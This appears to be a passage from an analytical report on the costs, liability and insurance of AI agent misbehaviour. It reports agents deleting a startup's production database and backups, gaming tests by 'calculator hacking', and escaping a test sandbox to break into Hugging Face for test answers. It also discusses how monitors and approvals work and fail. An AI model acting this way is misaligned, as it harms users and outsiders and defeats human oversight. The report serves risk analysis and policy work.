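| On one day in 10 million, a shared fault affects every run | 0.00001% | 10 million |

Even a very weak connection between runs has a large effect at this scale. If any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of events is:

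$$Nq(1-q)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

In the second row of the table, ρ is only about 0.0001, but with 10 million runs it makes the variance about a thousand times as large as it would be with independent runs.

Correlation also weakens the evidence from tests that find no misbehaviour. If a developer makes all 10,000 test runs on one ordinary day, the upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the misbehaviour rate applies only to conditions like that day's. If misbehaviour is concentrated on one day in 1,000, a test on a single day has a 99.9% chance of missing it. Spreading the runs over many days, software versions and tool settings gives better evidence than more runs under the same conditions.

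Within a single long task, a shared cause can make a chain of events much more likely than it would be if the events were independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones and a hidden condition that holds with probability *r*. If the condition holds, every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails. Each milestone tested separately has a success rate of *r*, so a tester who assumes independence would estimate the chance of passing both in two attempts as *r*², when it is actually *r*. If *r* is 1%, the estimate is a hundred times too low.

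Shared causes are common. The four break-ins by Claude models, for example, all happened in one partner's misconfigured evaluations. Wang and colleagues examined one set of 58 failed runs, and 26 of them ended because the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. These were failures more than misbehaviour, but anyone who relied on the answers would have been misled in the same way each time.

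A new model can introduce a fault for all its users at once, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking. Such a fault should also be easier to repair, since one change to the model reaches everyone, but calculator hacking still occurred in 35 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4.

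## How much harm each event does, and whether the worst events dominate

One deleted database can do more damage than thousands of cases of calculator hacking. Expected harm therefore depends on severity, the size of the harm done by one event, as well as on the number of events. If *qᵢ* is the chance that a run causes harm at severity level *i*, and *sᵢ* is the average cost of such an event, the expected harm from *N* runs is:

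$$H = N \sum_i q_i s_i$$

A level with a tiny *q* can still contribute most of the total if its *s* is large enough.

### Severity in the user reports

Reward Hacking in the Wild collected 3,607 public complaints. A language model rated their severity, and nobody has verified those ratings. The paper gives no dollar losses for the complaints, so the costs in this table are purely illustrative.

| Level | Meaning | Reports | Assumed cost each | Total | Share of total |
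|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 1,468 (41%) | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| Minor | Recoverable loss | 1,373 (38%) | $100 | $0.14 million | 0.1% |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 618 (17%) | $10,000 | $6.2 million | 4.9% |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 121 (3%) | $1 million | $121 million | 95% |

The other 27 reports have no rating. With these costs, the rated events average about $35,600 each, although four in five cost $100 or nothing.

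The share of total harm that comes from severe events depends mostly on how much more harm a severe event does than a significant one. There are 5.1 significant reports for each severe one, so severe events do more harm in total if each does more than 5.1 times as much harm as a significant event.

| Cost of a minor, significant and severe event | Severe share of harm | Average cost per event |
|---|---|---|
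| $100, $10,000, $10 million | 99.5% | $340,000 |
| $100, $10,000, $1 million | 95% | $35,600 |
| $100, $10,000, $100,000 | 66% | $5,100 |
| $100, $100,000, $1 million | 66% | $51,100 |
| $100, $1,000, $5,000 | 44% | $380 |

The last row is closest to the compilers' own statement that the worst cases cost "thousands of dollars". If they are right, severe events cause less than half of the harm in these reports, and the average event costs about a hundredth of what it would under the $1 million assumption.

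Mistakes in the ratings affect the total harm more than the share of it that comes from severe events. If half of the 121 severe events were really minor, severe events would still account for about 90% of the harm in the first table, but the total would fall by almost half.

Reporting bias can distort the average much more, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than an annoyance. Suppose they post about one in ten severe events, one in 100 significant events, and one in 1,000 of the rest. The rated reports would then represent 2.9 million events, of which one in 2,400 is severe. Using the costs in the first table, severe events would still cause 62% of the harm, but the average event would cost only about $680. A firm that multiplied its own incident count by the reported average of $35,600 would overestimate its losses about fiftyfold.

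Public reports may also understate the share of harm that severe events cause, because a company that loses its customers' data has legal and commercial reasons not to describe the loss on a public forum. If nine in ten severe events stayed secret and users posted all remaining events, severe events would cause 99.5% of the harm.

### Heavy tails

Losses have a heavy tail when very large ones are rare, but not rare enough to stop mattering to the average. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is:

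$$P(\text{loss} > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss, and α determines how quickly large losses become rare. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare if α is 2, but only ten times as rare if α is 1. When α is above 1, the worst fraction *f* of events causes a share *f*^(1 − 1/α) of all losses.

| α | Average loss ÷ median loss | Share of losses from the costliest 1% of events | Share from the costliest 0.1% |
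|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 10% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 5.9 | 66% | 53% |

With a tail like the one in the last row, past losses are a poor guide to future ones. Suppose the smallest loss is $100 and α is 1.1. The true average is then $1,100, and more than half of it comes from losses above about $53,000, which make up one event in 1,000. A firm with 1,000 past losses has a 37% chance of never having had one that large. Its average loss would then probably be around $500, and the firm couldn't tell from its own data that the true average is twice as high.

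When α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, so the average of recorded losses keeps jumping upwards as the record grows, until losses reach the largest size possible. The hundredfold steps in the first table imply a tail that heavy. About one in six of the events rated significant or worse is severe. If one in six severe events cost $100 million, and one in six of those cost $10 billion, each step up would add about 16 times as much to the total as the step below. The 95% share therefore results from choosing such large steps.

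Estimating α would require data on many losses measured in money, which the public collections of incidents rarely include. METR scores the incidents on its list by how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived people, not by cost.

### Losses in ordinary use

In April, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that provides software for rental businesses, in nine seconds. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted some clients' business, but that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, instead lists significant data loss.

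In the first table, this event would count as severe, at $1 million, if PocketOS lost its data permanently, and as significant, at $10,000, if it recovered the data. Anyone rating it on the day of the deletion would probably have chosen severe. Neither account gives a cost for the outage, which mostly affected PocketOS's clients and their customers.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial-services company was using an agent to reconcile its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted record and kept trying to repair it, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other services in under an hour. The company's bill was about $50,000. The agent also disrupted live transactions, but the account does not give the cost of that disruption.

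According to the analysis of user reports, losses are small because people still give agents small tasks. These two cases don't fit that explanation well. The PocketOS agent was doing a routine task, according to the OECD. Correcting one accounting record is worth perhaps $5 of a clerk's time, and the attempt cost 10,000 times as much. The damage depended on what the agent could access, which in both cases was worth far more than the task. A firm can cap some losses, such as a cloud bill, by setting a spending limit, but it can't cap losses from leaked data that way.

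The harm agents did at Amazon is harder to determine. Its retail site had several serious outages in one week in March, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The longest kept millions of customers from checking out or using their accounts for six hours. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference was removed before the meeting.

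The agent added no harm if the engineer would otherwise have read the same outdated page, but its advice was responsible for the whole outage if the engineer would otherwise have asked a colleague who knew better. Incident records rarely contain enough detail to tell which is true, and in this case even the number of incidents involving AI differed between the company's account and its own draft document.

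### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to get the test answers. OpenAI (2026) calls the incident "unprecedented".

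Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts or the software it distributes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and reached five customer datasets, a database and some of the company's source code.

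OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one victim was a customer of Modal Labs. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

Hugging Face rebuilt the affected systems, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and informed the police. Commercial AI models refused to help the company analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It instead used an open model on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

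OpenAI's investigation was much larger. By early August it had used 3 million GPU hours, which three experts valued at $4 million to $15 million, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). Some of that computing may have come out of the existing research budget, in which case it delayed research instead of adding to spending. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) puts the cost of a wider review at $500,000 a day in October, after OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by agents. A month at that rate would cost about $15 million, the highest estimate for the earlier investigation.

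OpenAI also paused parts of its training for two weeks and announced safeguards that increase the computing needed for some training by an average of 20% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The company said the safeguards were not a direct reaction to this incident, so only part of their cost is attributable to it.

Hugging Face has not published its own costs. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports a demand for $100 million, but that figure is not a measurement of the company's losses. TechSpot says Hugging Face's chief executive asked for transparency and computing power instead of damages. The known cost of the incident is roughly $4 million to $15 million, nearly all of it OpenAI's, and the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

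### Misbehaviour in the break-even calculation

In the earlier example, an agent that fails half the time still saves an average of $1,300 on a week-long engineering job. If one run in 10,000 does serious harm, that saving disappears only if the average harmful event costs at least $13 million. The table gives this break-even cost for other rates of harm and for cheaper work.

| Kind of run | Average saving | One event in 1,000 runs | One in 10,000 | One in a million |
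|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long engineering job | $1,300 | $1.3 million | $13 million | $1.3 billion |
| Office task in GDPval, with GPT-5 | $54 | $54,000 | $540,000 | $54 million |
| Half-hour errand | $15 | $15,000 | $150,000 | $15 million |

Thirteen million dollars is within the range that experts gave for the cost of OpenAI's investigation. If one run in 10,000 misbehaves, each of those runs would have to cost about as much as the known part of the Hugging Face break-in to cancel the savings on engineering jobs.

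Break-ins seem to be far rarer than that. Anthropic found four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in about 481 million transcripts. If each had cost $15 million, they would have added 12 cents to the cost of each transcript, less than 1% of the saving on an errand. The search covered only one kind of misbehaviour, and many of the transcripts were not ordinary agent runs, so 12 cents is not an estimate of the total cost of misbehaviour. But other kinds would have to cost more than a hundred times as much per transcript to cancel even the errand's saving.

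At the illustrative costs in the first table, an event costs $35,600 on average. If one run in 10,000 has an event, misbehaviour costs $3.56 a run, which is 0.3% of the saving on the engineering job, 7% on the GDPval task and 24% on the errand. Here too, agents remain well worth using even when severe events cause 95% of the harm from misbehaviour.

Misbehaviour does not outweigh ordinary failures in this illustration either. Half of the runs in the engineering example fail, and each failure wastes $700 on the run and the check, an average of $350 per run. If misbehaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, it costs more than this waste only if the average event costs more than $3.5 million. Bad results that nobody notices add to the cost of failure and raise this threshold.

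An average can still mislead a small firm. A firm that makes 100 such runs a year saves $130,000 a year. If one run in 10,000 causes a harmful event, the firm has about a 1% chance of such an event each year. An event that costs $13 million would wipe out 100 years of savings, and the firm would probably not survive. A large company making a million runs a year would expect 100 such events a year and could plan for them.

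### Whether rare harm dominates

The record so far gives some support to people who doubt that rare harm matters most. Most of the tens of thousands of episodes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing in September are not known to have harmed anyone. If 20,000 episodes cost $100 million in total, the average was $5,000 per episode, or 50 cents a run if one run in 10,000 led to an episode. These figures also fit a heavy tail, because the Hugging Face incident alone could account for a large part of the $100 million. In late September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called it the most severe incident so far, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

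The worst incidents also did not come from normal use. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately relaxed the safeguards in the tests that led to break-ins, and that experts blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. This is a good reason not to assume that an agent running office errands would do as much harm as the Hugging Face incident did, but a weaker reason to leave that incident out of the total. Developers have to test dangerous abilities before they release a model, so harm from those tests is part of the harm society bears from having agents.

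Many bad actions can also be undone. Nearly four in five user reports describe no real damage or a recoverable loss, and a firm with good backups can restore a deleted database in an afternoon. Reversing an action usually takes time and effort, as with PocketOS's 30 hours. Some actions cannot be reversed, such as posting an image publicly if someone then copies it. Parekh reports that OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites. OpenAI worked to remove most of them and said it could not notify the users.

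People doing the same work cause losses too. Suppose an employee's mistakes cost an average of $2 over the week-long job, and the agent's misbehaviour costs $3.56. Using the agent then adds $1.56 of harm. If the employee's mistakes cost $5 instead, using the agent reduces harm by $1.44. Without comparable measurements of people and agents, we can make only a rough comparison, using outages at Amazon's cloud business. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes a 15-hour outage the previous October as more serious because it disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services.

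People mostly make mistakes independently of one another, but thousands of firms may use the same model, so a single fault could affect many of them at once. When one online shop goes down, its customers can buy elsewhere, so competitors gain most of what it loses. When a shared fault takes down every shop at once, customers have nowhere else to buy, and specialists who could repair one system in a day have thousands waiting. The total harm is then greater than if the same outages had happened on separate days.

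This also limits the argument that benefits grow with use just as harm does. Benefits and harm grow at the same rate only if each event's cost is independent of the others, and shared faults make events more costly. Hugging Face could have been such a case. It has 200,000 business clients, according to Fortune (2026). If the agents had damaged software that those clients rely on, an average loss of $10,000 per client would have come to $2 billion, more than a hundred times the highest estimate for OpenAI's investigation.

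Hugging Face's users gained nothing from the test that put them at risk. Parekh lists other outsiders in the same position, including RubyGems, a service for programmers that had to shut down because of OpenAI's agents, and a United Nations trade-data site that the agents contacted more than 16,000 times. A buyer who compares savings only with their own losses leaves out the effects on outsiders.

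The strongest reason to think rare harm dominates concerns events that have never happened, such as an agent disabling hospitals or a power grid across a whole country. Suppose such a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and agents have been in heavy use for two years without one. The 95% upper limit on its frequency is then 1.5 a year, by the same reasoning that gives a limit of 3/*n* after *n* clean runs. Two years without a catastrophe therefore provide almost no evidence about whether to expect one every ten years or every 10,000.

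Any estimate then has to rely on arguments about what agents could do, what they have access to and who could stop them. A $1 trillion catastrophe adds $1 billion a year to expected harm if its annual probability is 1 in 1,000, and $100 million if it is 1 in 10,000. The $900 million difference is about seven times the illustrative cost of all 3,607 user reports, so disagreement about the catastrophe's probability can affect the estimate more than everything learned from the reports. Anthropic rates the catastrophic risk from misaligned models as "low" but gives no number, so its rating does not resolve the disagreement.

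## Who pays for the harm, and what prevention costs

Someone deciding whether to start a run has little reason to worry about a $1 trillion catastrophe, because almost all of the cost would fall on other people. The same applies to much smaller harms. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an external cost. If this cost is large enough, a run can be profitable for its user and still do more harm than good.

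### A profitable run that does net harm

The half-hour office errand saves its user an average of $15, before counting the cost of any misbehaviour. Suppose one run in 10,000 causes $200,000 of harm, for instance by leaking a customer list, and the user bears only $20,000 of it.

| Average per errand | For the user | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Saving before misbehaviour | $15 | $15 |
| Harm from misbehaviour | −$2 | −$20 |
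| Net value | +$13 | −$5 |

At 10 million errands a day, users would gain $130 million a day and outsiders would lose $180 million.

Stopping the errands would avoid the net loss, but making them safer may be better. Suppose a $3 precaution prevents 80% of the harm. Each errand then yields a net gain of $8 across everyone, including the user. But the user's gain falls from $13 to $11.60, because the precaution costs $3 and saves the user only $1.60, so a user who cares only about money won't buy it.

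Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can change that decision even if it works poorly. The $3 precaution pays for itself once outsiders recover about a tenth of their losses from the user. An equally effective precaution costing $12 would pay for itself only once they recovered 72%.

### Fault-based and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, or negligence, people pay for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay however careful they were. Either rule could get the user to buy the $3 precaution, but under negligence a careful user owes outsiders nothing for their share of the remaining $4 of harm, and so may run errands that aren't worth the remaining risk. If an errand saved only $5, a careful user would still gain $1.60 from it, while everyone together, including the user, would lose $2.

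Negligence also requires courts to decide what reasonable care is, and they have little precedent involving agents. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Matthew Tokson calls the question "a bit unwritten", because no agent had broken out of its sandbox and hacked outsiders before. Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, warns that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent if someone sued it over the Hugging Face incident, but that later defendants could not. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that if a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, courts should let a jury hear the case even without further evidence that the developer was careless.

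Critics of strict liability usually argue that it would discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply holds if developers can charge for the benefits their models provide. But if much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing, as with free software, a developer who must pay for all the harm might withdraw an agent that does more good than harm.

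Lawmakers also have to decide whether developers or users pay for harm. A liable developer will add the expected damages to its price, but if it sets a single price, a user who gives an agent a scratch folder pays as much as one who gives it a live database. If only users pay, the developer has less reason to repair a fault that affects all of them. *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) describes an alternative that makes liability depend on a defect in the model, divides the cost according to each party's contribution, and voids contracts that shift a developer's liability to other businesses. The second approach suits everyday harm better, because the developer controls the model and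 the user controls what it can access.

### When a firm cannot pay

Liability has less effect on a firm that could not pay the damages (Shavell, 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). A firm with $100 million can lose at most $100 million, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent $1 billion of harm than $100 million.

Suppose a firm's agents have a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and $2 million of precautions would halve that chance. The precautions are worth buying for society as a whole, because they prevent an average of $5 million of harm. But a firm can't pay more than it owns. Under strict liability, the precautions reduce its expected payment by 0.5% of its assets, so it gains by buying them only if it has more than $400 million. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precautions owes nothing, so they save it 1% of its assets, and it gains if it has more than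 $200 million.

Negligence therefore gives some medium-sized firms a better reason to be careful, provided that courts can recognise reasonable care, but it doesn't give one to a start-up with $5 million. Governments can require such start-ups to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital, or let victims claim from a richer company involved in the same agent run. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would partly do the last of these. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (National Law Review, 2025) reports that a business that deploys an AI system could ask to be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer is available and solvent.

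### The law in late 2026

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the blame. Foreseeability may be the hardest of these to settle, because autonomous systems can act in ways that neither developers nor users expect, as California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) points out.

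The clearest ruling so far on an agent's acts came in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose agent browsed and bought products in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts without identifying itself as an AI. In March a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. On 4 August a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the order because Amazon was unlikely to win under two laws against computer intrusion. The judges held that, under those laws, it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity.

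The judges' reasoning depended on how the agent worked, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The agent sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on the developer's servers or acts with more autonomy. The ruling is preliminary and leaves open claims for breach of contract or negligence. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports.

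Liability for the break-in at Hugging Face is harder to assign because no user asked for it. The federal intrusion law requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in, according to law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Victims may be able to sue the company that made the agent, the company that deployed it, or the company it broke into, and those companies could then sue one another.

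Many victims would also struggle to recover purely financial losses, which American negligence law often does not compensate unless there is also an injury or property damage. A shop that loses a day's sales because an agent took down its supplier's website might get nothing. A Senate draft described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* would let people claim for financial harm, among other losses.

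Two draft bills in the House of Representatives directly address harm to outsiders. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. In the errand example, this could shift the outsiders' $18 cost to the developer. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, by which time the time horizon would have doubled five times at the November rate. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

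VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) describes a Republican bill that would shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they train and specify their models. The idea is worth considering because, according to Ramakrishnan's article, the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. But a shielded developer would also save less money by preventing harm, so the shield would have to produce enough useful disclosure to make up for the weaker incentive.

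The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have dealt with these questions, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how agent incidents have since renewed calls for a replacement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a business such as PocketOS that loses its database.

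### What insurers will cover

Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a yearly premium, and an insurer that charges careful firms less gives firms a reason to take care. But many insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Ordinary liability policies with these exclusions may not cover an agent's misbehaviour.

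Dedicated policies fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell cover for legal claims that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected. That condition suits ordinary failures better than rare misbehaviour, because an agent that has always deleted a database once in 10,000 runs has not become worse. Every policy also has a limit. If an event costs $20 million and the policy pays at most $5 million, the firm owes the remaining $15 million, and the victims bear whatever it cannot pay.

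Agents are especially hard to insure because many can fail together for the same reason. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault at one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. Claims average $100 million a year, or $10,000 per firm. If the claims are independent, even a one-in-1,000 year brings only about 130 claims. The insurer needs about $30 million in reserve to cover the extra claims, and if investors expect an 8% annual return on that money, it adds $240 to each premium.

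Now suppose all the claims come from a shared fault that hits every firm at once, on average once in 100 years. Claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer needs about $10 billion for the bad year. An 8% return on that costs $800 million, which brings the premium to about $90,000. Nobody knows whether to expect such a fault once in 100 years or once in 20. An insurer can keep its price down by capping what it pays for any one shared fault, but then its customers lose their cover in the event that would ruin many of them.

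### What each precaution costs

A firm can also reduce the harm itself. The table gives rough costs of doing so for the week-long engineering job, which saves $1,300 on average. The agent runs for 14 hours and takes 840 steps, four of which are consequential actions. All the costs are assumptions, including $100 an hour for people's time.

| Precaution | Cost per run | Main effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|
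| Narrower permissions: two hours to set up, reused for 100 runs | $2 | Lowers the misbehaviour rate and the average harm |
| Separate backup: $20 a month, shared by 20 runs | $1 | Lowers the average harm |
| Approval of four actions, five minutes each | $33 | Lowers the misbehaviour rate |
| Automated monitoring, with one false alarm per run | $10 | Lowers the misbehaviour rate and the average harm |
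| Expert inspection of one finished run in 20 | $20 | Lowers losses from missed failures and finds misbehaviour to prevent later |
| A person watching the whole run | $1,400 | Lowers the misbehaviour rate and the average harm |

The first five together cost $66, about 5% of the saving. Watching the whole run costs more than the agent saves. Even if watching replaced the $400 check of the result, only $300 of the saving would be left. One person could watch several agents at once, but would then miss more.

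Narrower permissions cost very little to set up, but they can stop an agent from doing its assigned work. If they reduce the success rate from 50% to 48%, a person has to do the job in two more runs out of 100, which adds $80 to the average cost. That is more than the $66 for all five precautions, so it is worth checking which permissions successful runs use.

Backups help only if the agent can't reach them. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database. Backups also can't undo anything outside the firm's own systems. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat completed actions, including payments. Conventional software recognises a repeated request by its identifier, but an agent may word the repeat differently, so the identifier no longer matches. A record of completed payments, kept outside the agent, would reduce this risk for little money.

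Approval is most useful for actions that nobody can reverse, such as making a payment, releasing something publicly or deleting the only copy of a file. If the approver takes an hour to answer each request, the four approvals add four hours, which hardly matters for a job that would take an engineer a week. If the agent had to ask before every one of its 840 steps, approvals of 30 seconds each would cost $700, and a ten-minute wait for each would add 140 hours.

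Approvers who see hundreds of requests also tend to stop reading them. Sandboxing can remove the need for many of these requests, because an agent in a sandbox can edit files without affecting anything outside it. This lowers the cost of review and leaves approvers more attention for the requests that matter. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission requests from its coding agent by 84% in internal use.

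Approval uses up a larger share of the saving on small jobs. One minute of a person's time costs $1.67, or 11% of the errand's $15 saving. If the errand consisted of 20 refunds and each took a minute to approve, approval would cost $33, more than twice the saving. A firm could let the agent make refunds of up to $50 on its own and ask about larger ones, which would also limit the loss from any mistaken refund that nobody checked to $50.

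Most of the assumed cost of monitoring is staff time. At $1 per million tokens, a cheap model could read the 1.7 million tokens the agent produced and received for about $2, while five minutes of staff time spent on a false alarm would cost $8. A firm that ignores alarms to save money also loses the benefit of monitoring. Staff who check alarms can still misjudge a real one, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in.

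Inspecting one in 20 finished runs works well for common problems. If 1% of runs contain unrequested changes, an inspector will find the first after about 2,000 runs. If only one run in 10,000 contains them, finding the first takes about 200,000 runs and $4 million in inspections. Inspectors would find more problems by concentrating on runs with many consequential actions.

If the five precautions prevent 80% of the harm, they are worth $66 per run only when the expected harm exceeds about $83 per run. If one run in 10,000 leads to a harmful event, the average event would have to cost more than about $830,000. Using the illustrative costs for the user reports, the expected harm was only $3.56 per run. At that level, a firm should keep the backup, narrow permissions if this doesn't block useful work, and require approval only for the few actions that could do serious damage. If outsiders bear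 nine-tenths of the harm, then at the same event rate the firm would want all five precautions only when the average event costs more than about $8.3 million.

### Will buyers and insurers force agents to be reliable?

The optimistic view is that unreliable agents lose customers, because a buyer who has to clean up after one agent can switch to another. Developers also have a lot to lose. Forlini argued in August that OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident would probably affect the price of its planned share listing. A 1% fall in the value of a $500 billion company costs its shareholders $5 billion, hundreds of times the highest published estimate of the cost of OpenAI's investigation.

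A single buyer can seldom tell which agent is safer. Suppose one agent seriously misbehaves once in 10,000 runs and another once in 100,000. A firm that makes 1,000 runs a year has about a 10% chance of seeing serious misbehaviour that year with the first agent and 1% with the second. It will probably see none with either, and so choose the cheaper or faster one.

Insurers could make the comparison for their customers. With 10,000 such firms, an insurer would expect 1,000 events a year from the first agent and 100 from the second, and could charge more to cover the first. Car and fire insurers have long rewarded safer equipment in this way. Some insurers also examine agents before covering them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, links its insurance to an audit of the agent.

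Competition can work against this. OpenAI's new training safeguards take a lot of computing power, which a rival that did without them could use to build a better model. Investors and customers also respond mainly to incidents they hear about, which gives a developer a reason to disclose fewer. Still, misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests has fallen quickly without any law that makes developers compensate outsiders for harm, so commercial pressure and developers' own concern about safety evidently have some effect. Progress has been slowest on cheating, which is also the kind of misbehaviour buyers are least likely to notice.

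Insurers cannot fix outside harm by themselves, because they charge only for losses their customers would have to bear. In the errand example, a user who is not liable for harm to outsiders needs cover for only $2 of expected harm per run, so the premium would leave out the other $18, however much the insurer knew about the agent.
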